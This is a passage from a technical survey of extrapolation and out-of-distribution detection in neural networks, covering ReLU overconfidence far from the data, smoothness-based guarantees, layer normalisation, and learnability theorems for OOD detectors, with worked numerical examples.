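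We can make the second definition concrete by setting a minimum density, or a maximum distance from the training examples in a network's feature space. Someone has to choose the threshold in both cases, and a density also changes when we describe the same inputs in different coordinates.

A further definition asks whether models that agree on the training data also agree on the new input. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, states the underlying result for polynomials: if we allow a high enough degree, infinitely many of them match to within a small tolerance throughout the hull and differ outside it. For example, take training inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with correct outputs equal to the inputs. Both of these functions fit perfectly:

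f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

Between 0 and 3 they differ by at most 0.1, but at x = 5 the first gives 5 and the second gives 17. We cannot tell from the training data which is right. If we allow only straight lines, f is the only candidate, so there is no disagreement. This definition therefore depends on which models we allow.

The definitions conflict in a version of the cat-and-dog problem where a single number describes each animal. The cats' numbers follow a bell curve centred on −5 and the dogs' numbers follow one centred on 5. Both curves have standard deviation 1, and cats and dogs are equally common. The training cats lie between −8 and −2, and the training dogs between 2 and 8. One new input is at 0, in the gap between the groups, and another is at 8.5, just beyond the training dogs.

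| Rule for extrapolation | Input at 0 | Input at 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull | No | Yes |
| Outside the support | No | No |
| Density below 0.0001 | Yes | No |
| More than 1 unit from any training example | Yes | No |
| Models with a single cut-off, all correct on the training data, disagree | Yes | No |

The input at 8.5 is almost certainly a dog, while the one at 0 is equally likely to be either. The hull rule flags only the input at 8.5, even though it is the easier one to classify. Barbiero and colleagues also note that a model may predict better just outside the hull, close to known points, than in a sparse region inside it. The last three rules agree in this example, but other models or thresholds could change that. Models with several cut-offs could disagree at 8.5 too, and a stricter density threshold would flag both inputs.

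Distance in feature space also depends on what the network has learned. In one of Yousefzadeh's examples, a small deliberate change made the network misclassify a CIFAR-10 image as an aeroplane. The change reduced the image's distance to the hull from 0.845 to 0.640, so the image would have seemed more familiar by that measure. The problem was visible in its distance to the decision boundary, which was only 0.0001.

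### When extrapolation succeeds

No definition of extrapolation can add information that is missing from the data. If a function is flat across the training range and turns sharply just beyond it, no number of examples from inside the range will reveal the turn. Engelke and colleagues note more generally that any statistical guarantee for a region without data needs further assumptions.

One such assumption limits how fast the function can change. Engelke and colleagues describe work by Pfister and Bühlmann that assumes the derivatives outside the support stay within the bounds they have inside it. Suppose the slope stays between −2 and 2 and the function equals 5 at the edge of the data. Three units beyond the edge, its value must lie between −1 and 11. The assumption therefore gives a range of possible values rather than a single one, and the range widens steadily with distance from the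 data.

Stronger smoothness assumptions can give better guarantees. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies models trained on inputs whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1, then tested on inputs from a larger box. Earlier guarantees typically added a penalty for the difference between the training and test distributions. If that difference is fixed, adding training examples doesn't reduce the penalty, so these guarantees cannot show that the error will shrink to zero.

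Adcock and colleagues prove that the error can shrink to zero for *holomorphic* functions, which are smooth enough to extend to complex numbers. The behaviour of such a function in one region determines it in the next, which rules out the sudden turn described above. Their condition uses a number bᵢ for each variable, smaller when the function is smoother in that variable, and an overall allowance ε. If the test box reaches from −ω to ω in every coordinate, the bᵢ have to shrink quickly enough from one variable to the next and satisfy

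[(ω + √(ω² − 1))^(2/p − 1) − 1] × (b₁ + b₂ + …) < ε.

Here p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the model learns. With m noise-free examples, the largest error falls roughly as m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors, so p = 1/2 gives an error proportional to about 1/m. For p = 1/2, the factor in square brackets is about 2.8 for a box 10% wider than the training range and about 17 for one 50% wider. The sum of the bᵢ can therefore be only about a sixth as large for the wider box as for the narrower one.

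High dimensionality does little harm here, although it made interpolation nearly impossible in the hull experiments. Adcock and colleagues show that when the function depends ever more smoothly on its later variables, the error can shrink at the same rate on the larger box as on the training range. The box can extend without limit in the later variables, though learning is then slower. The test inputs may come from any distribution inside the box, including one entirely outside the training support.

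Their experiments included a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and a fluid-flow problem. In both, the error on shifted inputs fell as the training set grew, though more slowly than the error on familiar inputs. The theorem covers only the best-fitting members of particular families of polynomials and of networks built from smooth tanh units. It does not cover ReLU networks, whose outputs eventually continue in straight lines. It also assumes a smooth target, which suits many physical equations better than it suits classification, where the label changes abruptly from cat to dog.

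Extreme value theory makes an assumption about the tail of a distribution instead. Engelke and colleagues explain that, for most well-known distributions, the amounts by which measurements exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ and a shape γ, with larger γ for heavier tails. If a fraction q₀ of measurements exceed u, the level that only a smaller fraction q will exceed is about

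u + (σ/γ) × [(q₀/q)^γ − 1].

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 independent measurements of a river's flow exceed 500 cubic metres per second, and that fitting those 100 gives σ = 100 and γ = 0.2. The formula then predicts that one measurement in 100,000 will exceed about 1,990, which is probably well above anything in the sample. But this estimate is sensitive to the shape γ. It would be about 1,500 with γ = 0.1 and about 2,800 with γ = 0.3. Only the largest measurements help to estimate γ, so it may be uncertain even with a big dataset.

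A similar idea applies to classifiers that receive unusually large inputs. Engelke and colleagues describe a result for classes whose distributions are *regularly varying*, which means that far from the origin an input's direction becomes nearly independent of its size. A classifier can then ignore size and learn from the directions of its largest training inputs. As inputs grow larger, the best classifier that uses only direction comes arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier. However, these methods assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so they can help with a record flood on the same river but not with a picture of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs.

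Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, seem to extrapolate well without any comparable guarantee. In training, the model receives a training image with added noise and learns which direction leads back to less noisy images. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim et al., 2025) shows that these noisy inputs occupy thin shells around the training images. In d dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ nearly always has a length close to σ√d, so a noisy image lies at about that distance from its original. At most noise levels the shells do not overlap, and the correct direction inside each shell leads back to its training image. A model that followed the exact training solution everywhere would therefore only reproduce its training images.

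Song and colleagues tracked a trained model as it generated images and found that it left the shells after a few steps. Larger models matched the training solution more closely inside the shells and less closely outside them. In a controlled experiment, Song and colleagues kept the training solution fixed but enforced it over a wider region by adding noise to more and more images. The model went from generating new images to copying old ones. This suggests that the model can generate new images because it is free to depart from the training solution outside the shells. The images count as successes if they are new and look realistic, which is a looser standard than a correct label. Song and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

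The definitions also give different answers in this case. The added noise follows a bell curve, which has nonzero probability density at every point, so the model never extrapolates under the support definition, but it extrapolates for most of the process under the definition based on the density of training inputs. Song and colleagues call this extrapolation because the model has left the region where it was trained, but they also describe it geometrically as interpolation among training images.

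## Theory: what networks predict far from their data

A trained network returns an output for every possible input, but the training data constrain that output only at the training examples. For example, if a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is always zero in the training data, the data can determine w₁, but every value of w₂ fits them equally well. At x₂ = 1, the model could therefore output anything. This problem is usually called *underdetermination*.

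The value of w₂ depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the training error. Here w₂ has no effect on that error, so it keeps its random starting value. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight a little at each step, would bring it to zero.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a similar result for networks. For some networks, weights that minimise the training error can still produce arbitrarily large outputs on some inputs. Any guarantee about predictions far from the data must therefore rely on the architecture, the training procedure or both.

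### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

Many networks are built from *ReLU* units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network has one input x and two such units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and its output is h₁ − 3h₂. When x is below 0, both units output zero, so the network does too. Between 0 and 1, the network's output is x. Above 1, it is x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − 2x, however large x gets.

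*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that larger ReLU networks behave in the same way. For a fixed pattern of units that are on and off, each layer is an *affine* function (a linear function plus a constant) of the layer before, so the whole network is affine too, f(x) = Vx + a. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N such patterns, so it has finitely many affine pieces. The inputs that produce a given pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex region.

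Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight ray away from the origin. The ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, because the region would also have to contain the points in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves, and from there on the network is a single affine function. The argument also covers networks with convolutions, residual connections, and average or max pooling.

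### Why confidence approaches 1

In the last region, the logit of class k at the point αx is αsₖ + aₖ, where sₖ is the slope of that logit along the ray. If class 1 has the largest slope, its softmax probability is

p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(s₁ − sₖ) + aₖ − a₁)), summing over the other classes.

Every s₁ − sₖ is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and p approaches 1. The constants affect only how large α must be before p is close to 1.

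A network that outputs logits x and −x for two classes gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all its training inputs lay between −1 and 1, the network would be more confident at x = 5 than on any of them.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie for the largest slope. It requires an unbounded input space and that no two classes have identical rows in V, the matrix of slopes. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition on V unless its output were constant. However, the output can be constant along some directions. If every hidden unit is off, as in the two-unit example below 0, the logits and the confidence stop changing.

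Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only moves the overconfidence farther from the data. Dividing by 10 in the two-class example lowers confidence at x = 5 to 0.73, but it reaches 0.99995 again at x = 50. The architecture matters more. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps that are centred on the training examples and fade with distance. Far from every example, all the logits are close to zero, so the class probabilities are nearly equal, as Hein and colleagues prove.

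### How soon the line begins

The argument from finitely many regions does not show where the last region starts, and it could start far beyond any input of interest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks' predictions along directions from the origin become close to linear almost immediately outside the training range. The straight lines they fitted there always explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

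They also proved a version of this for infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent in very small steps. At distance t along a ray, the difference between the slope and its final value is at most proportional to 1/t. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the linear result to deeper networks. It also showed that networks whose layers multiply signals together can continue as curves instead, with a degree no higher than the number of multiplied layers.

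If the true function is linear, a straight continuation is correct only when the network has learned the right linear function. Xu and colleagues prove that it will learn this function, given enough data, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. When they restricted some coordinates to positive values, or held one coordinate constant, the error outside the training range was much larger. They connect this to datasets in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing, as in Waterbirds.

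ReLU networks cannot extrapolate most curved functions, and the ones tested failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. A different activation function helped only when it resembled the target function. For example, two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic well, but four-layer ones did not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a general rule behind these successes and failures. It argues that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. For a ReLU network, the true function must consist of affine pieces, and the training data must reveal all the places where the pieces meet. A network trained on an interval around zero can learn |x| and continue it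 correctly beyond that interval. A network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if trained on only three it would miss the other forty-seven.

Their measurements include networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other, but a network that combines units growing in opposite directions can grow on both sides. They trained a network with 64 such units on x² between −3 and 3. It had 34 units with positive input weights, which grew to the right, and 30 with negative ones, which grew to the left. Its final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, when the correct answer is 40,000. Fourteen of fifteen such networks, of various widths, grew without limit on both sides. In the exception,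 every input weight was positive, and the left side levelled off.

This is good evidence about the shape of the continuation, but some inexact models can still be useful outside their training range. Between −6 and 6, twice the training range, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks in the same test. Under Adcock and colleagues' theorem, an approximation can also have a small error on a larger box if the target is smooth enough. Rocha and colleagues' proposed rule concerns exact answers at any distance, a much stricter requirement.

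### Gaussian processes and layer normalisation

A *Gaussian process* predicts a value together with a measure of uncertainty. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the assumed covariance between the outputs at two inputs. With noise-free training outputs y and a prior mean of zero, its predictions are

mean = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y and variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input, and K holds those between the training inputs themselves.

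A *stationary* kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, and the most common ones approach zero as that difference grows. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and a single training example with input 0 and output 2, the predicted mean at x is 2exp(−x²/2) and the variance is 1 − exp(−x²).

| Input | Predicted mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

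By x = 3 the training example has almost no influence, and the variance has returned to its prior value of 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to improve decision trees, which normally predict a constant beyond their training data. In a simulated example, the improved model continued the trend with widening uncertainty intervals.

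The widening comes from the kernel, not from evidence about distant inputs. For a fixed kernel, the variance formula does not include the training outputs, so it can overstate the uncertainty when the data do determine the answer. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a ripple whose frequency changes with distance from its centre. Recovering the exact rule settled 56.3% of the distant test cases, yet distance-based methods rated those cases as the most uncertain.

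Averaged over random starting weights, the predictions of an infinitely wide network after training equal the mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues use this known result to show that the predictions of ReLU networks without normalisation can grow without limit, because the kernel grows with the size of the input. Adding one *layer normalisation*, which rescales a layer's activations to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keeps the kernel bounded, so the average prediction stays bounded however far the input is from the training data.

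In one experiment, finite networks learned to predict a structural property of proteins from examples with small surface areas. All the networks did about equally well on proteins with small surface areas, but on those with larger ones, the networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation and the network without it explained 31%. A bounded prediction can still be wrong, however, and layer normalisation would do harm if the true trend continued to rise.

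*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) notes that layer normalisation also stops a classifier's confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, because the logits stay bounded. The bound on confidence may still be high, since a difference of 10 between two logits gives a confidence of 0.99995. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training set, does not provide such a bound.

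### Remedies for far-away inputs

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to the use of a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian network averages its predictions over many plausible settings. In the two-class example, the difference between the logits has a slope of 2. Suppose that slope is instead uncertain and follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Far to the right, positive slopes give near-certainty for one class and negative slopes give near-certainty for the other, so the average confidence approaches the share of positive slopes, about 97.7%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that this limit, though below 1, can be far from an even split, and proposes adding infinitely many features to correct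 it.

Rashid and colleagues instead add a class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the features, but the added logit is a weighted sum of the *squared* features, with positive weights. If the features grow in proportion to distance, the added logit grows with the square of distance and must eventually exceed the others. If we give the two-class example a third logit, 0.1x² − 3, the first class still has a probability of 0.996 at x = 5, but the added class has the largest logit beyond about x = 12.4. The guarantee does not determine where this happens, so for OOD inputs closer to the data, the method relies on training the added class on outlier examples. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the combined confidence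 falls far from the data.

Hein and colleagues' remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), leaves the architecture unchanged. Half the images in each training batch are noise. For each noise image, the procedure searches for a small alteration that makes the network as confident as possible, then trains the network to be less confident on the altered image. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, ACET reduced average confidence on altered noise from 100% to 11% without increasing the test error. Training on noise without the search reduced it only to 98.5%.

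The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET, because they still consist of ReLU units. To see how much farther from the training data ACET had pushed the high-confidence predictions, the researchers multiplied noise images by increasing factors until each network reached 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the results to valid pixel values and counted how many still gave a confidence above 95%.

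| Training images | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, ACET | Still confident after clipping, ordinary | Still confident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10^15 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

### Images and near-OOD inputs

Pixel values are bounded, so images cannot be scaled up forever, and Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to them. The clipping test shows that ordinary networks can still be overconfident on valid images, but it used images chosen to produce high confidence, which are a poor guide to the unfamiliar images a system is likely to receive.

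*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite tendency for more natural changes to the inputs. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data. The constant was close to the best single prediction that could be made without using the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that prediction is a probability of 10% for each class.

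Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers. Noisy or rotated images produced activations that matched the weights less well, so the signal weakened from layer to layer and the network's constants dominated the output. This is compatible with the theorem about confidence, because scaling an input up eventually strengthens the signal, whereas these changes weakened it. In the two-class example, the unfamiliar images would lie near x = 0 rather than x = 5. The tendency has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

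A designer can arrange for the constant to be a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is −3.5, so a network that predicts the average reward for each answer will decline. These networks declined more often as the images became less familiar. But Rocha and colleagues warn that a fallback to the average can be more dangerous than a runaway prediction, because people are less likely to question a plausible number.

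The drift towards a constant can also be too weak to rely on. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 76% on CIFAR-100 images and 82% on noise. All three are far above the 10% of a uniform prediction over ten classes, and the network was more confident on noise than on CIFAR-100.

These theorems describe what happens as α grows without limit, which has little bearing on detecting near-OOD images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, contain similar photographs with the same range of pixel values. When Hein and colleagues used confidence as the OOD score for the CIFAR-10 network, ACET raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.1% against house numbers but slightly lowered it, from 85.6% to 85.2%, against CIFAR-100.

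## Theory: when detection can be learned and what can be guaranteed

A detector has to separate two distributions after seeing examples from only one of them. Whether more training examples will bring it close to the best possible detector depends mostly on what we assume about the other distribution.

### The best test needs both densities

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test flags an input x when the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) exceeds a threshold. The training data contain information only about the denominator.

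Suppose ID values follow the standard bell curve, and OOD values follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The ratio is then

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2).

The likelihood ratio rises with x, so the best test flags every value above a cut-off. A cut-off of 1.645 keeps false alarms to 5%. If the OOD mean is −2 instead, the ratio becomes exp(−2x − 2), which falls as x rises, and the best test flags values below −1.645. The ID distribution is the same in both cases, so we could not determine which test to use from any amount of training data.

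| Rule, each rejecting 5% of ID values | OOD caught, mean 2 | OOD caught, mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag values above 1.645 | 63.9% | 0.01% |
| Flag values below −1.645 | 0.01% | 63.9% |
| Flag low density (beyond 1.96 on either side) | 51.6% | 51.6% |

If the sign is wrong, the best test for one source catches far less than the 5% of OOD values that random flagging would catch. Flagging low-density values is a reasonable compromise between these two sources, but it would miss nearly all values from the narrow bell curve described earlier.

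Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which OOD distributions matter. This is because any detector that accepts some inputs will miss everything from an OOD source that produces only inputs the detector accepts.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that flagging inputs with low ID density is the best test if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. The OOD density in the likelihood ratio is then constant, so only the ID density matters. Methods that train on a chosen set of outliers assume instead that future OOD inputs will resemble that set. According to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022),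 many of these methods estimate combinations of the same few quantities, despite their different designs.

A system that also classifies its inputs has a second reason to decline, since it may be unsure of the label. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that the best rule for declining combines the likelihood ratio with the classifier's expected error if the input is ID. The rule declines when a weighted sum of the two is too high. A blurred animal can exceed the limit because of its expected error and an aeroplane because of its ratio, so a detector that uses only one of these numbers will generally do worse than the best rule.

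### Overlap and the impossibility theorems

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, study when a detector can approach the best possible performance. They call a pair of one ID and one OOD distribution a *domain*. The learner knows a collection of possible domains but not which of them it faces. It must choose a rule h that either gives an input one of the known labels or flags it. If a share α of future inputs is OOD, the rule's error is

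R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

where R_in is its error on ID inputs and R_out is its error on OOD inputs. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm, given n ID examples, produces rules whose expected error exceeds that of the best available rule by at most ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) has to work for every domain in the collection. Ordinary classification can meet a requirement of this kind for every distribution, provided the set of available rules is not too flexible. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection cannot.

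Their argument starts from a condition that any learnable problem of this kind must satisfy when α is unknown:

min R(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h), for every α from 0 up to but not including 1.

In words, a single rule must be able to come as close as we like to both the lowest error on ID inputs and the lowest error on OOD inputs. The bell curves with means 0 and 2 violate this condition. Accepting everything brings R_in to zero and flagging everything brings R_out to zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half the inputs are OOD, the best rule flags values above 1 and is still wrong 15.9% of the time. If only a tenth are OOD, the best cut-off rises to about 2.1. The training examples contain no information about α, so the learner cannot tell which cut-off to use.

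Detection is also unlearnable whenever the ID and OOD distributions overlap and the available rules can bring each kind of error to zero separately. If the collection of domains includes every possible domain, detection is unlearnable for any set of rules that can separate ID from OOD inputs in at least two ways.

Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α. We can illustrate it with the same bell curves. Scoring by x gives an AUROC of 92.1% against the OOD source with mean 2, and scoring by −x gives 92.1% against the source with mean −2. Against an even mixture of the two, the best possible score is the distance from zero, which gives only 85.5%. No single score is best for both sources, and we cannot tell from the ID data which source to expect.

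The problem can remain even when the two distributions do not overlap. Suppose the ID inputs are 0 and 2, equally common, and every OOD input is 1. Perfect detection is possible in principle, but not with a single cut-off. If a tenth of the inputs are OOD, the best single-cut-off rule accepts everything and is wrong 10% of the time. If half are OOD, the best rule accepts only one of the two ID values and is wrong 25% of the time. Because the best rule depends on the proportion of OOD inputs, the learner again needs to know α.

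Fang and colleagues' general version covers sets of rules with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes classification learnable. But when the supports are disjoint, it makes OOD detection unlearnable if, for each input, some available rule can flag it, and there is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension.

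### Settings in which detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large network can make detection learnable when the supports are disjoint and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of digital images of a given size is finite. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7,398 such images. However, a learner that accepts only the exact images it has already seen would satisfy the theorem, because it would eventually see nearly all the common ones. After training on any sample that anyone could collect, it would still reject almost every new photograph.

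Detection is also learnable when there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the rules are compatible with them, meaning that for each ID distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest error both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. The excess error then falls almost as fast as 1/√n.

Another positive result assumes that the density of an even mixture of ID and OOD inputs stays between 1/b and b for some constant b. No part of the input space is then nearly empty, so a region with no ID inputs must contain OOD ones. The learner can use this fact to find a good boundary if the available rules include a perfect one and are not too flexible as a set. The assumption is strong because the OOD inputs have to fill all the space that the ID inputs leave.

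### How much separation is enough

Garov and Chaudhuri, in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, drop the limit on the available rules and ask which properties of the data make detection learnable. They distinguish two kinds of learnability. Under *uniform* learnability, we can calculate in advance, from the accuracy and confidence we want, a sample size that is sufficient for every domain in the collection. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm must still stop and return an accurate rule with the chosen confidence, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the domain, with no upper limit across domains.

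| Assumptions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has bounded size |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has bounded size |
| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
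| Disjoint supports, a convex ID support and an ID density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with bounded size |

*Disjoint supports.* Suppose a learner receives 1,000 different numbers between 0 and 1. If the source can produce any number in that interval, the detector should accept the numbers between the examples. If the source instead draws from a fixed list of a billion numbers, with OOD inputs in between, the detector should reject any number not on the list. A thousand draws from such a list would almost certainly all be different, so the learner cannot tell these cases apart. Collecting more examples does not help in general, because the list could be longer.

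Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every domain with disjoint supports, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If a tenth of the inputs are OOD, this limit is 9%, only one percentage point below the error of a detector that accepts everything. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is uniformly learnable whenever a set of rules simple enough for ordinary classification contains a perfect one.

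*A minimum gap.* If every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example without accepting any OOD inputs. With more examples, this accepted region covers more of the ID support, and the learner can keep sampling until new ID examples almost never fall outside it.

If the ID support also has a bounded size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. For example, if ID inputs lie in a square with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, we can divide the square into 225 cells, each small enough that one training example makes the detector accept its whole cell. Whatever the ID distribution, about 8,300 examples then keep the expected share of rejected ID inputs below 1%. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives about 10^15 cells and 4 × 10^16 examples. Without a bound on size, the ID data could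 form any number of distant clusters, so no single sample size is enough for every ID distribution.

*Smooth densities.* Even without a minimum gap, detection is learnable if one of the densities f cannot change too abruptly. The formal condition is Hölder continuity,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ,

with known constants C and γ. If the OOD density is smooth and the supports are disjoint, the OOD density is zero at every ID input and must stay low nearby. In one dimension with C = 2 and γ = 1, for example, at most 2% of OOD inputs lie within 0.1 of a given ID example. The learner can therefore accept small balls around its examples, as it does when there is a gap. If the ID density is smooth instead, few ID inputs lie close to the OOD support, and the learner can estimate the ID density and accept the regions where it is high. These results matter because they cover some near-OOD problems,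 for which Fang and colleagues had left learnability as an open question.

*Convex ID supports.* If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training examples, so a learner can accept the hull without accepting any OOD inputs. In one dimension, accepting only the hull is enough to learn detection, but in two dimensions it can fail. Suppose 99% of ID inputs lie on a circle and the other 1% inside it. New points on the circle fall outside the hull of the training examples, so the learner rejects at least 99% of new ID inputs.

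If the ID distribution must have a density, this case cannot arise, because the circle itself then has zero probability. As the sample grows, its hull eventually covers nearly all the ID inputs. This may happen very slowly, though, because most of the inputs could lie in a thin band just inside the circle. The thinner the band, the more examples the learner needs, so we cannot calculate a sufficient number in advance.

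A perfect detector exists in all these settings, and Garov and Chaudhuri show that when one exists, knowing α does not affect whether detection can be learned. Knowing α can help when the distributions overlap. In the bell-curve example, a learner that knows both α and the OOD source can choose the right cut-off, although it will still make some errors.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Many detectors estimate the density of the ID data and flag inputs where it is low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that this can fail even if the estimate is exactly right, because density depends on how we describe an input. For example, we could describe the same photograph as a list of pixel values, a compressed file or a list of features. Le Lan and Dinh adopt the principle that an anomaly detector with unlimited data should judge an input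 equally unusual under any two descriptions that can be converted into each other without loss.

Density violates the principle. If z = f(x) is a new description of a single number x, its density is

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

so density falls where f spreads values apart and rises where it squeezes them together. For the standard bell curve, we can take f to be the cumulative distribution function, which replaces each value with the probability of drawing a smaller one.

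| Original value x | Density of x | New value z | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.99997 | 1 |

In the original description, the value 0 has about 3,000 times the density of the value 4. In the new one, the density is the same everywhere between 0 and 1, because the slope of the cumulative distribution function is the density. We can still recover x exactly from z, but a detector that uses density can't flag 0.99997 without also flagging 0.5. A test of whether an input lies in the typical set fails too, because it compares the input's log-density with the average, and in this description the two are always equal.

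Other changes of description can reverse the ranking. If the slope of f at x is the square of the original density p(x), the new density is 1/p(x), which is about 2.5 at x = 0 and about 7,500 at x = 4. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of description can give each point almost any density, even in many dimensions and even when the change affects only one of them.

The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because a change of description divides p(x | OOD) and p(x | ID) by the same factor, which cancels. Flagging low density is the best test for uniform OOD inputs, but inputs that are uniform in one description will usually not be uniform in another. A detector that uses only the density of pixel values therefore makes an assumption about the OOD inputs, whether or not its designer intended one.

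That assumption may be reasonable. A designer with reason to think that anomalies are spread out in a particular set of measurements can justifiably flag low density there. Le Lan and Dinh claim only that using density requires assumptions that designers should state, not that density is always useless. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath emphasise another cause of failure, errors in the estimated density. The experiments on density models are relevant to both explanations.

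*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) maps each image to the random noise from which a generative model would have produced it, then tests whether that noise looks like an ordinary sample from a bell curve. The probability of a region, unlike the density at a point, does not depend on how the data are represented. But someone still has to choose which region counts as unusual. For example, under the standard bell curve, the values above 1.645 have a total probability of 5%, and so do the values within 0.063 of zero.

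### Conformal p-values

It is possible to limit false alarms without knowing either density. The method uses any OOD score and a set of *calibration* examples, which are ID inputs that played no part in training the model or designing the score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the p-value of a new input x as

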